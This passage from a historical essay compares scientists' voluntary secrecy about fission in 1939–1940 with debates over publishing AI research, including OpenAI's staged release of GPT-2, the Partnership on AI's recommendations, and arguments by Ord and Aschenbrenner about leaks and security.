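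MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to its research overall. The research did not succeed as MIRI had hoped. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* explains that Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to feel that their efforts on alignment had failed, and that the organisation turned to policy and public outreach. Outsiders who haven't seen the withheld ideas can't judge whether publishing them would have sped up AI. Historians can at least try to make that judgement about the fission papers withheld in 1940, because the physicists published them after the war.

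### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model weights. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release this version. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

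OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Yet the model sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company then released larger versions over nine months.

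| Month in 2019 | Largest model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement that other organisations could adapt for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

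OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

OpenAI published what GPT-2 could do and roughly how to build it. It withheld mainly the weights, and anyone who could pay for the training could produce their own. The physicists in 1940 had withheld the results themselves. Readers of OpenAI's paper learned that a larger model with more data wrote much better text, and so knew that building one was worth the money. Fermi's measurement, had it been published, would similarly have shown a German reader that graphite was worth reconsidering.

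OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer would do so at first, and that everyone else would have time to prepare. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months. Szilard's 1939 terms would have delayed papers until there was no harm to fear, which might never have happened. OpenAI's aim was more modest and easier to achieve. OpenAI cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as precedents and did not mention nuclear physics.

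OpenAI shared the larger GPT-2 models with four research partners, much as Szilard had wanted to send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories. Solaiman and colleagues reported that each agreement took extensive negotiation, and warned that every additional partner made a leak more likely.

### A student's decision

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6 month follow up*. Nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. The company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which worked with the University of Washington, had also held back their larger models. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

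Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to ending the withholding of the largest GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he described spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on a copy of the model, using computers that Google lent him free of charge. On 6 June he announced that he would release the copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

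Three OpenAI researchers talked with Leahy for about an hour. He found them respectful and learned more about the possible dangers, but he wasn't convinced. He changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI. On 13 June, Leahy explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he still believed most of his arguments for releasing GPT-2. But he thought someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns and not punishing anyone for a delay.

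Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much worse than the original. In his *Addendum* (2019), he reported that GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his copy 109 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where a lower score is better. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. He withheld it anyway, partly because somebody might use it as a starting point for a better model, and partly because releasing it would undermine his argument.

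Like Joliot, Leahy had a result that another group wanted kept from the public, and he could release it without anyone's permission. Joliot accepted the principle of secrecy in 1939 but thought it would not work because too many laboratories were outside the agreement. Leahy did not need to believe that everyone else would hold back, because he wanted to establish the principle even though he thought secrecy was probably unnecessary in this case. He complied with the group's decision while keeping his own opinion, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend to people who disagree with a group.

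He also had less to lose by holding back. OpenAI had already published the discovery, so he couldn't win priority for it, and he had no patents or laboratory funding at stake. In the game of trust described earlier, he had little to gain by publishing alone. Because he held back publicly, people praised him for it, a reward Szilard could hardly have offered Joliot for keeping a secret.

The way people approached Leahy probably mattered too. He talked at length with the people who had made the original decision, and he had set his own deadline more than three weeks ahead, while Joliot dealt only by letter and cable with physicists who had little standing. Leahy could also see that OpenAI was withholding its own model, whereas Joliot had to take others' word that they were withholding their work.

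Leahy's decision kept such models from the public only until August, when two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a similar one. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that many others could do the same without any experience of language modelling, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. One group's refusal to withhold its work was again enough to make the result public, though in 2019 not every other group gave up withholding in response.

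### What OpenAI concluded in November

OpenAI released the full model in November. Other organisations had already released larger ones, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give developers an example of a complete staged release, as its *GPT-2 1.5B release* explained.

Before releasing the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts out of ten. The average score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter one, but only to 6.91 for the largest. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version.

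OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's texts, but OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If 100 of every 10,000 articles come from a machine, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine writing would correctly flag 95 of them. It would also flag 495 articles by people, so fewer than one flag in six would be right. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about ten flags in eleven would be right.

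Solaiman and colleagues had also watched online forums where people might plan to misuse the model. They found some discussion, which had declined by mid-May, and almost no sign that anyone had the skill to act on it. They thought press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the discussion, which would mean that OpenAI's public warning had drawn the attention of some of the people it was worried about. They added that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and that staged release would mainly affect less capable groups.

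The lack of misuse does not show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. Later events support this explanation. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a similar model for around $20, and that much larger ones were openly available. Jack Clark, who helped make the decision at OpenAI, reflected that a person can be right about what will eventually happen but wrong about when. Szilard had made a similar mistake in 1936, when he withheld observations of a heavy neutron that did not exist.

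Leahy's argument for restraint could hold even if the withheld model was harmless, provided that withholding it made it easier to withhold a dangerous one later. Wellerstein's view that the failed attempt at secrecy in 1939 prepared the way for the secrecy of 1940 partly supports this, but false alarms might just as easily make people ignore the next warning.

Solaiman and colleagues found it harder than they expected to learn what other laboratories were doing. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether others would soon publish similar systems, and afterwards it often could not find out how far attempts to copy the model had got. Laboratories normally keep unpublished work private, so one that wants to coordinate a delay may not know whom to ask. Pegram similarly could not tell in 1939 who had joined Szilard's scheme. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better channels between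 laboratories, simpler arrangements for sharing models with outside testers, and clearer methods for weighing risks before publication.

### Publicity and the concentration of power

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, described a largely negative reaction, including the accusation that OpenAI was seeking media attention. The company did get attention by describing a model as too dangerous to release. Publicity would have defeated Szilard's purpose, but OpenAI could benefit from it even if its fears were sincere, so outsiders could not easily tell whether those fears or the publicity mattered more to the company.

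Howard did not say whether OpenAI should have released the model, but he made the case for release because he thought that side had received little careful discussion. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in the online magazine The Gradient, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop and argued that people would learn to distrust text as they had learned to distrust photographs. The magazine also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which accepted that the model used much the same methods as published ones but argued that GPT-2's performance showed how much more those methods could do with greater resources.

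Because GPT-2's methods were public, withholding the weights mainly affected people who could not afford to train a model. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, while Leahy could attempt to reproduce GPT-2 only because Google gave him the computing power. Critics could reasonably object that the restriction kept a useful tool from students and small universities while large companies built their own. Solaiman and colleagues recognised this problem and said that private sharing should not put researchers with few resources at too great a disadvantage. Secrecy about fission in 1940 had also favoured a small group, but its members were not selling anything, whereas OpenAI charged outsiders for access to its next model, GPT-3, and kept the weights.

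Leahy later helped to found EleutherAI, which released large language models to the public. The group's *Why release a large language model* argued that well-funded organisations were already acquiring such models, and that the most dangerous 1 per cent of users would probably do more than 99 per cent of the damage. If those users could get the technology anyway, withholding it would mostly hinder people who wanted to study it. The argument is strong where the worst users have money and skill, but weaker for spam or harassment, which people with neither can carry out once somebody gives them a finished tool.

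Whittlestone and Ovadya, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced such disputes to disagreements over how harmful misuse and secrecy are, whether withholding a result would prevent much harm, and whether researchers should start practising now for more dangerous systems. Szilard and Fermi had argued about the harms of misuse and secrecy, and Joliot had doubted that withholding results would prevent much harm. Leahy changed his mind because of the case for practising early. The paper's own examples came from biology and computer security.

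### When publication helps attackers

Researchers who favour publication often cite computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker, who fixes it, and the finder then publishes the details so that others can protect themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford asked whether the same reasoning applies to AI. They argued that publication gives knowledge both to people who might misuse it and to people who might prevent misuse, so what matters is which group it helps more.

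Shevlane and Dafoe identified several factors that affect the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders. One is counterfactual possession, their term for whether attackers would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. If they would, publication gives them little. The balance also depends on how well each side can use the knowledge, whether publication brings more people to work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how easily it can spread. The table applies these factors to a software flaw, the number of neutrons per fission and GPT-2. The judgments about fission and GPT-2 are not Shevlane and Dafoe's.

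| Question | Software flaw | Neutrons per fission, 1939 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because they look for flaws too | Germany probably would have within months | Skilled groups could train their own; most individuals could not |
| Who could use it? | Many attackers, and the software's maker | Only governments, after years of work | Anyone with moderate programming skills |
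| Would publication bring help? | Yes, the maker can start on a repair | It alerted Britain as well as Germany | Yes, it supported research on detection |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually, a corrected program | None against the explosion itself | Only in part, through detectors and sceptical readers |
| Can the defence spread easily? | Yes, as an update | Not applicable | Slowly, because readers have to change their habits |

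Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that openness favours defence just because it often does in computer security, where a company can repair its software. They reasoned that nobody can repair people's tendency to believe a convincing fake.

They also rejected the argument that a researcher may as well publish because somebody else will. Fermi had used this argument after the first French note, and Pegram accepted it after Joliot's refusal. It can be a good reason for one laboratory acting alone. But researchers choosing a rule for their whole field can't assume that the others will publish, because the rule would change what they publish. The argument still has force if, as Joliot expected, some researchers would ignore the rule.

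Shevlane and Dafoe used nuclear examples, including the Manhattan Project and research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, but they did not mention Szilard or the voluntary secrecy of 1939 and 1940.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

OpenAI had asked for shared rules, and from 2019 it worked on them with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups. The results appeared in May 2021 as the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which made six recommendations:

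1. Researchers should report what their work adds, its possible consequences and how much computing power it used.
2. They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, before a paper is ready to publish.
4. They should praise researchers who identify harms in their own work.
5. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
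6. They should set up a separate review for papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

The sixth recommendation most resembles Breit's committee. Experts from several fields would consider a paper that was good enough to publish but might do serious harm. They could ask the authors to remove parts, release the work in stages, or limit access to the code to people the experts had vetted. The Partnership wanted to keep this decision separate from the fifth recommendation so that authors would not fear rejection for describing a danger honestly. Breit had not needed this precaution because his reviewers already knew what they were looking for.

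| | Breit's committee, 1940 | Partnership on AI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Breit and five other scientists for all cooperating journals | A separate panel of experts for each conference or journal |
| Who is bound | Nobody by law, but authors could hardly publish in America without a cooperating journal | Only conferences and journals that choose to take part |
| What authors receive | Later publication with the original date and an acknowledgement | Praise, with proposals for protecting their credit |

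AI researchers could avoid such a review much more easily than the physicists could. They often put papers and code online themselves, so rejecting a risky paper from a conference might do little to stop it from spreading. Reviewers in AI were also overworked, and they had no agreed list of dangerous subjects, whereas Breit's reviewers in 1940 only had to judge whether a paper might help someone use fission.

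A Partnership on AI page about the project offered several remedies for authors who feared losing credit to a competitor during a delay. A researcher could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the paper that reveals nothing about its contents but later proves that the paper existed. A journal could record the date and postpone publication, as Szilard had proposed in 1939. Researchers could also keep a log of accepted but delayed papers, which would give employers evidence of work that nobody could yet read. This would help young scientists, the group for whom Szilard had wanted extra pay. The page discusses the Manhattan Project and the American rule that makes nuclear information secret from its creation, but it does not mention Szilard or Breit, whose arrangements were much closer to the Partnership's proposals.

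The Partnership also recognised that companies could use safety as an excuse to protect valuable property. An independent reviewer could help prevent this. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by Stanford University researchers, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in staged releases. Testers would then have less reason to fear that a company would exclude them for publishing unflattering results. Breit's committee had been fairly independent of the authors it judged, though Pegram and Wigner sat on it while their own colleagues were withholding papers.

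The Partnership on AI looked to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government on dangerous biological research, as a model for a body that could advise the whole field of AI. It saw limits to this model because the board covers only one country and once recommended removing parts of a paper, then reversed itself after the authors revised it. The United States had created the board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The Partnership hoped that AI researchers would not wait for a comparable event. American physicists had also acted only in a crisis, accepting Breit's committee as France was falling.

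## Studies that stressed leaks and the costs of secrecy, 2021 to 2022

In March 2021, two months before the Partnership on AI made its recommendations, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) described how badly nuclear secrecy had served the United States after the war, in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Toby Ord's 2022 history of the bomb gave evidence of how much had leaked. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that they disagreed about secrecy, with Ord more sceptical of it than Grace.

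Grace and the later studies covered partly different subjects. Grace studied physicists who chose to keep their own results from Germany, whereas the later studies dealt mostly with secrecy that the Army enforced and that the Soviet Union was very good at evading.

### Decisions made without the facts

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms, and by the end of the year the talks had failed. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy made American policy worse and agreement less likely.

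General Groves largely decided who could know what, and he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents lacked the facts. The most important of these arguments was about how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last. Groves expected it to last a long time, partly because the United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium. But he treated the purchases as a state secret, so few people could question his estimate. Bush, his deputy James Conant and Szilard all thought the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but the rules on sharing information kept them from making their case. President Truman believed Groves, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

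Military planners had the same trouble. They did not know how many bombs the United States had, because the number was secret from them too. In January 1946 one committee chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed it would need 196 bombs, half of them in reserve, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

Secrecy also made it easier to frighten people. When newspapers reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, support for international control fell sharply. Groves may have been the newspapers' source. Scientists also became more reluctant to argue for cooperation as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate them.

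Scientists had already lost one chance to act on their own. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and Churchill refused. CERN Courier recounts that Einstein then suggested that scientists themselves approach leading colleagues in other countries. Bohr, who had insisted in 1939 that secrecy must never enter physics, thought they should obey the wartime security rules.

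Ord adds a case in which the lack of outside criticism could have mattered far more. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea, which could then spread around the world. Further calculations soon convinced him and his colleagues that this could not happen. They were right, but no physicist outside the project could check their work, and the people who did check it wanted the bomb. In 1954 Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a somewhat similar calculation when it assumed that one isotope of lithium would add nothing to the explosion of a hydrogen bomb. The Castle Bravo test was three times as powerful as predicted. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in 1942 needed to be below 1 per cent, and he doubts that it was.

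These are strong objections to letting one office control information, but weaker ones to Szilard's proposals, in which everyone inside the circle could read and criticise everything. A secret project can also get some of the benefit of outside criticism. Ord suggests that Los Alamos could have asked one team to make the best case against going ahead, and another to redo the calculations from scratch.

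Secrecy also probably did little to cause the failure of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves think the talks would have failed anyway, because the two countries had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. They note that secrecy can help governments cooperate, as when President Nixon approached China, because it lets leaders make offers that a hostile public would punish. Still, Szilard's kind of secrecy led to Groves's within a few years, and anyone who proposes it has to explain how to prevent the same result.

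### Feasibility as a secret

Ord considers the mere fact that a bomb was possible one of the most important secrets. Governments deciding whether to fund one did not know whether it would cost millions or billions, or take years or decades. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass. In February 1940, Frisch and Peierls put it at a pound or two of uranium-235. In 1941 the British thought a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

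Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the losers get nothing. The comparison is loose, because a government trying to build a bomb has to spend more than some unknown minimum as well as outbid its rivals, but it does explain why governments hesitated. Suppose a bomb would be worth four times what a government could afford to spend on it, and the government thinks there is a one in five chance that this sum would be enough. On average it would get back only 0.8 times what it spent (0.2 × 4), so it should keep its money. Once it learns that the sum is enough, it can expect to get back four times what it spends, even though it has learned nothing about how to build a bomb.

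The Soviet Union expanded its project in 1942, after its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again straight after Hiroshima. The response to Hiroshima is better evidence for Ord's claim, because by then the Soviets knew that a bomb would work. In 1942 they knew only that others were trying to build one, and they assigned a few dozen people to the project. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Britain also restarted its project after Hiroshima.

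Germany had part of this secret and did not use it. According to Ord, its physicists built a test reactor in April 1942 that produced more neutrons than they had put in, three months before the Americans achieved this. Heisenberg realised after the war that the result had shown a self-sustaining reaction to be within reach, and that the physicists could have used it to ask for a much bigger programme.

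An AI company can hardly keep its systems' capabilities secret for long, because it has to demonstrate them to sell the systems. In 2019, OpenAI had revealed what GPT-2 could do while still withholding the model.

### What the spies could carry

Ord divides the work of making a bomb into "insight", the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that takes a lot of money or less skilled labour. Measured in dollars, the American programme was mostly grind. It cost $1.83 billion, of which two thirds went on building the facilities and about 8 per cent on scientific work. At its peak it employed some 125,000 people. Ord points out that these figures make insight look easier than it was, because no country could have found many more first-rate physicists at any price.

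He uses the distinction to explain what was difficult, but it also shows that a leak can give away an insight, which a spy can copy onto a few sheets of paper, while leaving the recipient to build the factory.

In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, noted that his latest batch of leaked documents came to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet later put the total at 10,000. One of the main sources was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who went to Los Alamos with the British. Another was John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, who passed on a summary of the British report on the bomb in September 1941. Briggs was still keeping the report from American scientists, so the Soviets saw its conclusions at about the same time as the Americans, and perhaps a little earlier.

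Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after the breakthrough. The table shows some of the leaks he lists alongside earlier events in the British and American work.

| What the Soviets learned | When | Earlier event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the British report | September 1941 | Report finished, July 1941 | 2 months |
| Reactors can run on natural uranium | March 1943 | Szilard's lattice, July 1939; first working reactor, December 1942 | 3 months from the reactor, 3 years 8 months from the lattice |
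| Reactors make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb | March 1943 | Turner's letter, May 1940; plutonium identified, early 1941 | 2 to 3 years |
| Very detailed design of the plutonium bomb | October 1945 | First test, July 1945 | 3 months |

The time between a breakthrough and its leak depends a good deal on what counts as the breakthrough. The lattice and plutonium, the two ideas that Szilard had helped keep out of print in 1940, took longer than Ord's upper limit to reach the Soviets, if the count starts when someone first had them. Later leaks were much quicker, and by then there were more documents and more people who could copy them.

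### Why safety work should not wait

Ord concludes from this history that research on AI safety and control has to go on alongside the work that makes AI more powerful. Some people have suggested making AI more powerful first and working out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. This plan needs a leading developer that can pause for safety work without losing its lead. Los Alamos leaked even though it was an isolated laboratory under military guard in wartime, and Ord expects that an AI developer with equally good security would lose its key ideas about as fast. Its rivals would then be "only just behind", and it would have almost no time for safety.

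The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if ideas leak, rivals must be only just behind. A developer's lead lasts for the time the ideas take to leak plus the time a rival needs to use them. The Soviets had a very detailed bomb design by October 1945 but needed almost four more years to test a bomb, in 1949. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos and still took until 1952. Laborious work explains much of the delay. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that the knowledge needed for a bomb soon escaped, yet only nine countries have one today.

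Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years in building the bomb. By that estimate, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying instead of four, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and a third. This was a serious loss, but the United States kept most of its lead.

In AI the second part could be much shorter. It mostly requires computing power, and a leading company's closest competitors already have plenty of that and the engineers to use it, so they might put a stolen method to work within months. A thief who takes the model weights does not even have to train a model. A small laboratory could do much less with a leaked method, but the close competitors are the ones that make it dangerous for the leader to stop and work on safety. Ord's argument is therefore probably stronger for AI than for the bomb.

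That doesn't hold across his whole range, though. Suppose safety work takes six months, as in the example of Bostrom's argument about openness, and a rival needs three months to use what it learns. If the information leaks after two months, the leader has only five months, which is too short, but if it leaks after two years, the leader has 27 months, which is more than enough.

Ord thinks companies would find it even harder to keep secrets than the Army did. This seems right. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI research is far more public and international than nuclear work was, and people who move from one AI company to another take what they know with them. Ord also raises the main objection, that only the Soviets spied so successfully and they had unusual advantages. They had built up their networks before the war, and at Cambridge alone about 150 people belonged to communist cells. Their best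 sources rarely wanted money, and many were helping a country that was then an ally. Ord answers that a belief in open technology could motivate people in the same way. The two students who released their copy of GPT-2 did act on principle, although they acted openly and had stolen nothing.

A rival can also have the same idea independently, so the conclusion does not depend on spies. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer all saw within about a week of one another that fission might allow a chain reaction.

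Ord's evidence counts less against Szilard because, as far as anyone can tell, German spies learned very little. The secrets leaked to the Soviet Union, which nobody in New York had been thinking of in 1940. They also only had to be kept until Germany lost the war. A secret that will come out in three years is worth keeping if the danger will be over in two, or if somebody uses the time to prepare. An AI developer that gained six months through secrecy and used them to make its model more powerful would not have improved safety.

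Even Groves accepted limits on secrecy. He expected scientists to talk once they went home after the war, so he commissioned Smyth's history, which made much of the story public but left out a smaller number of facts. Anyone who revealed those facts could face prosecution.

### A race with one runner

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, made a different criticism. Szilard and his friends believed they were racing Hitler to the bomb, but Germany had dropped out by June 1942, three months before Groves took charge of the American project. Belfield thinks that by pressing for the project and joining it, the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons into the world a decade early. He compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A secret estimate in 1961 found it had four,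 against about 40 American ones. He worries that people who care about AI safety will one day help rush the development of advanced AI because they wrongly believe a dangerous rival is about to build it first.

The figure of a decade is a guess, but Einstein came to a similar view of his own part. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb.

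Ord still thinks the race was reasonable, and Belfield largely agrees that the scientists could not have known better when they began. Fission was discovered in Germany, which had an official programme before the Americans had spent anything. Germany also spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. The American plutonium works took only a fifth of the bomb budget, so Germany might have been able to afford that route even if it could not have built the huge plants for separating uranium-235.

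Belfield's criticism applies much more to building the bomb than to keeping papers secret. If the other side turns out not to be racing, a physicist who withheld a paper has lost some credit and slowed down some colleagues, while one who helped to build a bomb has helped to create the danger. In the spring of 1940, Szilard was right that Germany was working on uranium. But the same fear led him both to urge secrecy, which was easy to undo, and to help build the bomb, which was not.

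Secrecy made the mistake harder for Joseph Rotblat's colleagues to notice. Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany. Late in 1944 he learned that there was no German bomb programme to deter and resigned, and the authorities made sure that he did not tell the others why. But some of them could have found out the same thing, and no other scientist left for that reason. People who have given years to a project don't easily stop, whatever they learn about its original purpose.

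Earlier in the war, Rudolf Peierls found one good clue in a German physics journal that listed the lectures at every university each term. In an interview for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he recalled that nearly all the German physicists were in their usual places and teaching their usual subjects, with Heisenberg one of the few exceptions. He trusted the lists because "you can't fake that" without people in the town noticing. A similar list for Britain or America would have looked very different. Germany therefore seemed to have no crash programme, and Peierls could see this because it had not tried to hide where its physicists were.

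The Allies may have kept other clues from each other. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) says that by the summer of 1942 the British knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, and did not tell the Americans. This is a popular account, and two addresses would not have proved much. Ord is also puzzled by how little the Allies spied on the German project before the Normandy landings of 1944, so at least some of their ignorance was their own doing.

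Not knowing what a rival was doing could increase the danger. In late 1942 American scientists began to fear that Germany had been running a reactor for years and might use its radioactive waste to poison food. By the middle of 1943 some of them were working out how to make such a weapon, including which isotopes the body would absorb best. They stopped when they decided that Germany was unlikely to try it.

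More openness could also have intensified the race. Ord thinks that if Germany had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, it would very likely have expanded its programme instead of dropping it. Learning that a rival is far behind slows a race down, while learning that it is close speeds it up, and Ord does not claim to know which effect is larger on average. But it is possible to learn how hard a rival is trying without learning how its work is done, as Peierls did from the lecture lists. AI companies could likewise let outsiders see how much computing power they are using for a project without publishing their methods, though a company that was far ahead might not want its rivals to know even that.

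### Who gets to speak

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied why the atomic scientists had so little influence on what happened to the bomb. In *Linkpost*, Langosco (2022) quotes their conclusion that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably has to be the one making them. The scientists' prestige, expertise and access to a president were not enough. Langosco was fully persuaded only of a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with.

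Secrecy was part of the reason. Roosevelt kept nuclear policy to a handful of officials, and according to Ord, Bush told the scientists not to discuss it or suggest ideas. When Bohr pressed for an approach to the Soviet Union, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to put him under surveillance. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes Szilard's 1945 visit to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard complained that he and his colleagues did not know enough about the government's plans for the bomb, and asked for scientists to discuss the matter with the Cabinet. Byrnes saw this as meddling.

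Szilard might not have got much further in an open debate. Palladium blames his lack of political skill more than secrecy, and contrasts him with Bush, who won Roosevelt's approval for the NDRC in under ten minutes after weeks of groundwork with other officials. But Szilard did better after the war, when he could argue in public. He campaigned in the newspapers and in Congress against leaving atomic energy to the Army. The 1946 Act put it under civilian control, which annoyed Groves so much that he wondered whether Szilard had written the law.

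## From voluntary restraint to proposals for enforced secrecy, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used Szilard's campaign for secrecy to argue that AI research needed something close to military security, although by the autumn of 1945 Szilard was trying to keep atomic research out of the Army's hands. The security chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay series, *Situational Awareness*, begins with the evening in Princeton when Bohr told Szilard, Wigner and Teller that secrecy must never enter physics. Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that because Fermi kept quiet about his graphite measurement, the Germans could not correct Bothe's error, and that this "ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

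### The graphite story as an argument for state security

Aschenbrenner thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, by about 2027. He expected China to try very hard to steal it. He thought the theft of model weights would matter most once AGI existed, but that protecting algorithmic secrets was already urgent because companies were then working out the methods needed to build it.

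He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold every year, or tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. American export controls on chips made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. A rival that stole a few years' worth of methods would therefore gain much more than it had lost to the export controls.

Thousands of employees could see the companies' most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and people talked about those secrets at parties in San Francisco. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people needed to know the details of a new method. Limiting access to them could greatly reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of leaking the secret in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak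 that year is then more than 99 per cent with 5,000 people and about 5 per cent with 50.

This is compartmentalization, the rule that Szilard blamed in 1945 for delaying the bomb. Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow research down, and uses the example of a 10 per cent loss of speed. Over two years that is about two and a half months of progress, a small loss if the alternative is that China gets everything at once. But he compares perfect security with no security. If the secrets would leak anyway after a few months, or if rivals would soon find the same methods, the security achieves much less for the time lost.

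Aschenbrenner gets some of the history wrong. He dates Fermi's measurement to the autumn of 1940, as some histories do, but it was made that spring. Germany's project also had other shortages, so one missing number can hardly have doomed it. He writes that secrecy "was finally imposed, just in time", which suggests that some authority stepped in, but Fermi withheld the result at Pegram's request. Physicists kept this secret without the state, yet it is Aschenbrenner's main example in arguing that only the state can keep such secrets.

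The example also concerns a different danger, since Szilard worried about Germans reading published research, while Aschenbrenner worries about theft. Los Alamos is the closer precedent for theft. The government ran security there, yet Soviet spies got the design of the bomb within months, as Ord describes. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record is imperfect. He argues that security only has to stay ahead of the effort China is making at the time, and he doubts that China has yet made its greatest effort.

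He thinks private companies could protect themselves against ordinary industrial spying, since some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. A determined state would be much harder to stop. He cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if this were its highest priority, even after a crash programme by the company. The expert thought that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 per cent. Under such a project, researchers would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and people who leaked secrets could go to prison.

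Aschenbrenner has another reason for involving the government, and the comparison with 1939 fits it better. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown falls behind competitors that do not, even when the country would be better off if they all accepted it. Joliot similarly objected to withholding papers when other laboratories might publish. A government can address this problem by binding every company at once, but only within its own country.

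### Two reasons for wanting a lead

Aschenbrenner wants secrecy partly to keep the United States ahead of China, because he expects very advanced AI to decide military competition. He also wants time for safety work, a reason similar to Bostrom's. He argues that a lead of one to two years would allow an extra six months of this work, but a lead of one or two months would not.

Szilard had only the first of these purposes, in a narrower form. He wanted to stop Germany from getting a bomb first, and he had no plan to use the time gained to make the bomb safer. His circle also included people in more than one country, whereas the security clearances Aschenbrenner proposes would limit the secrets to people whom one government had approved.

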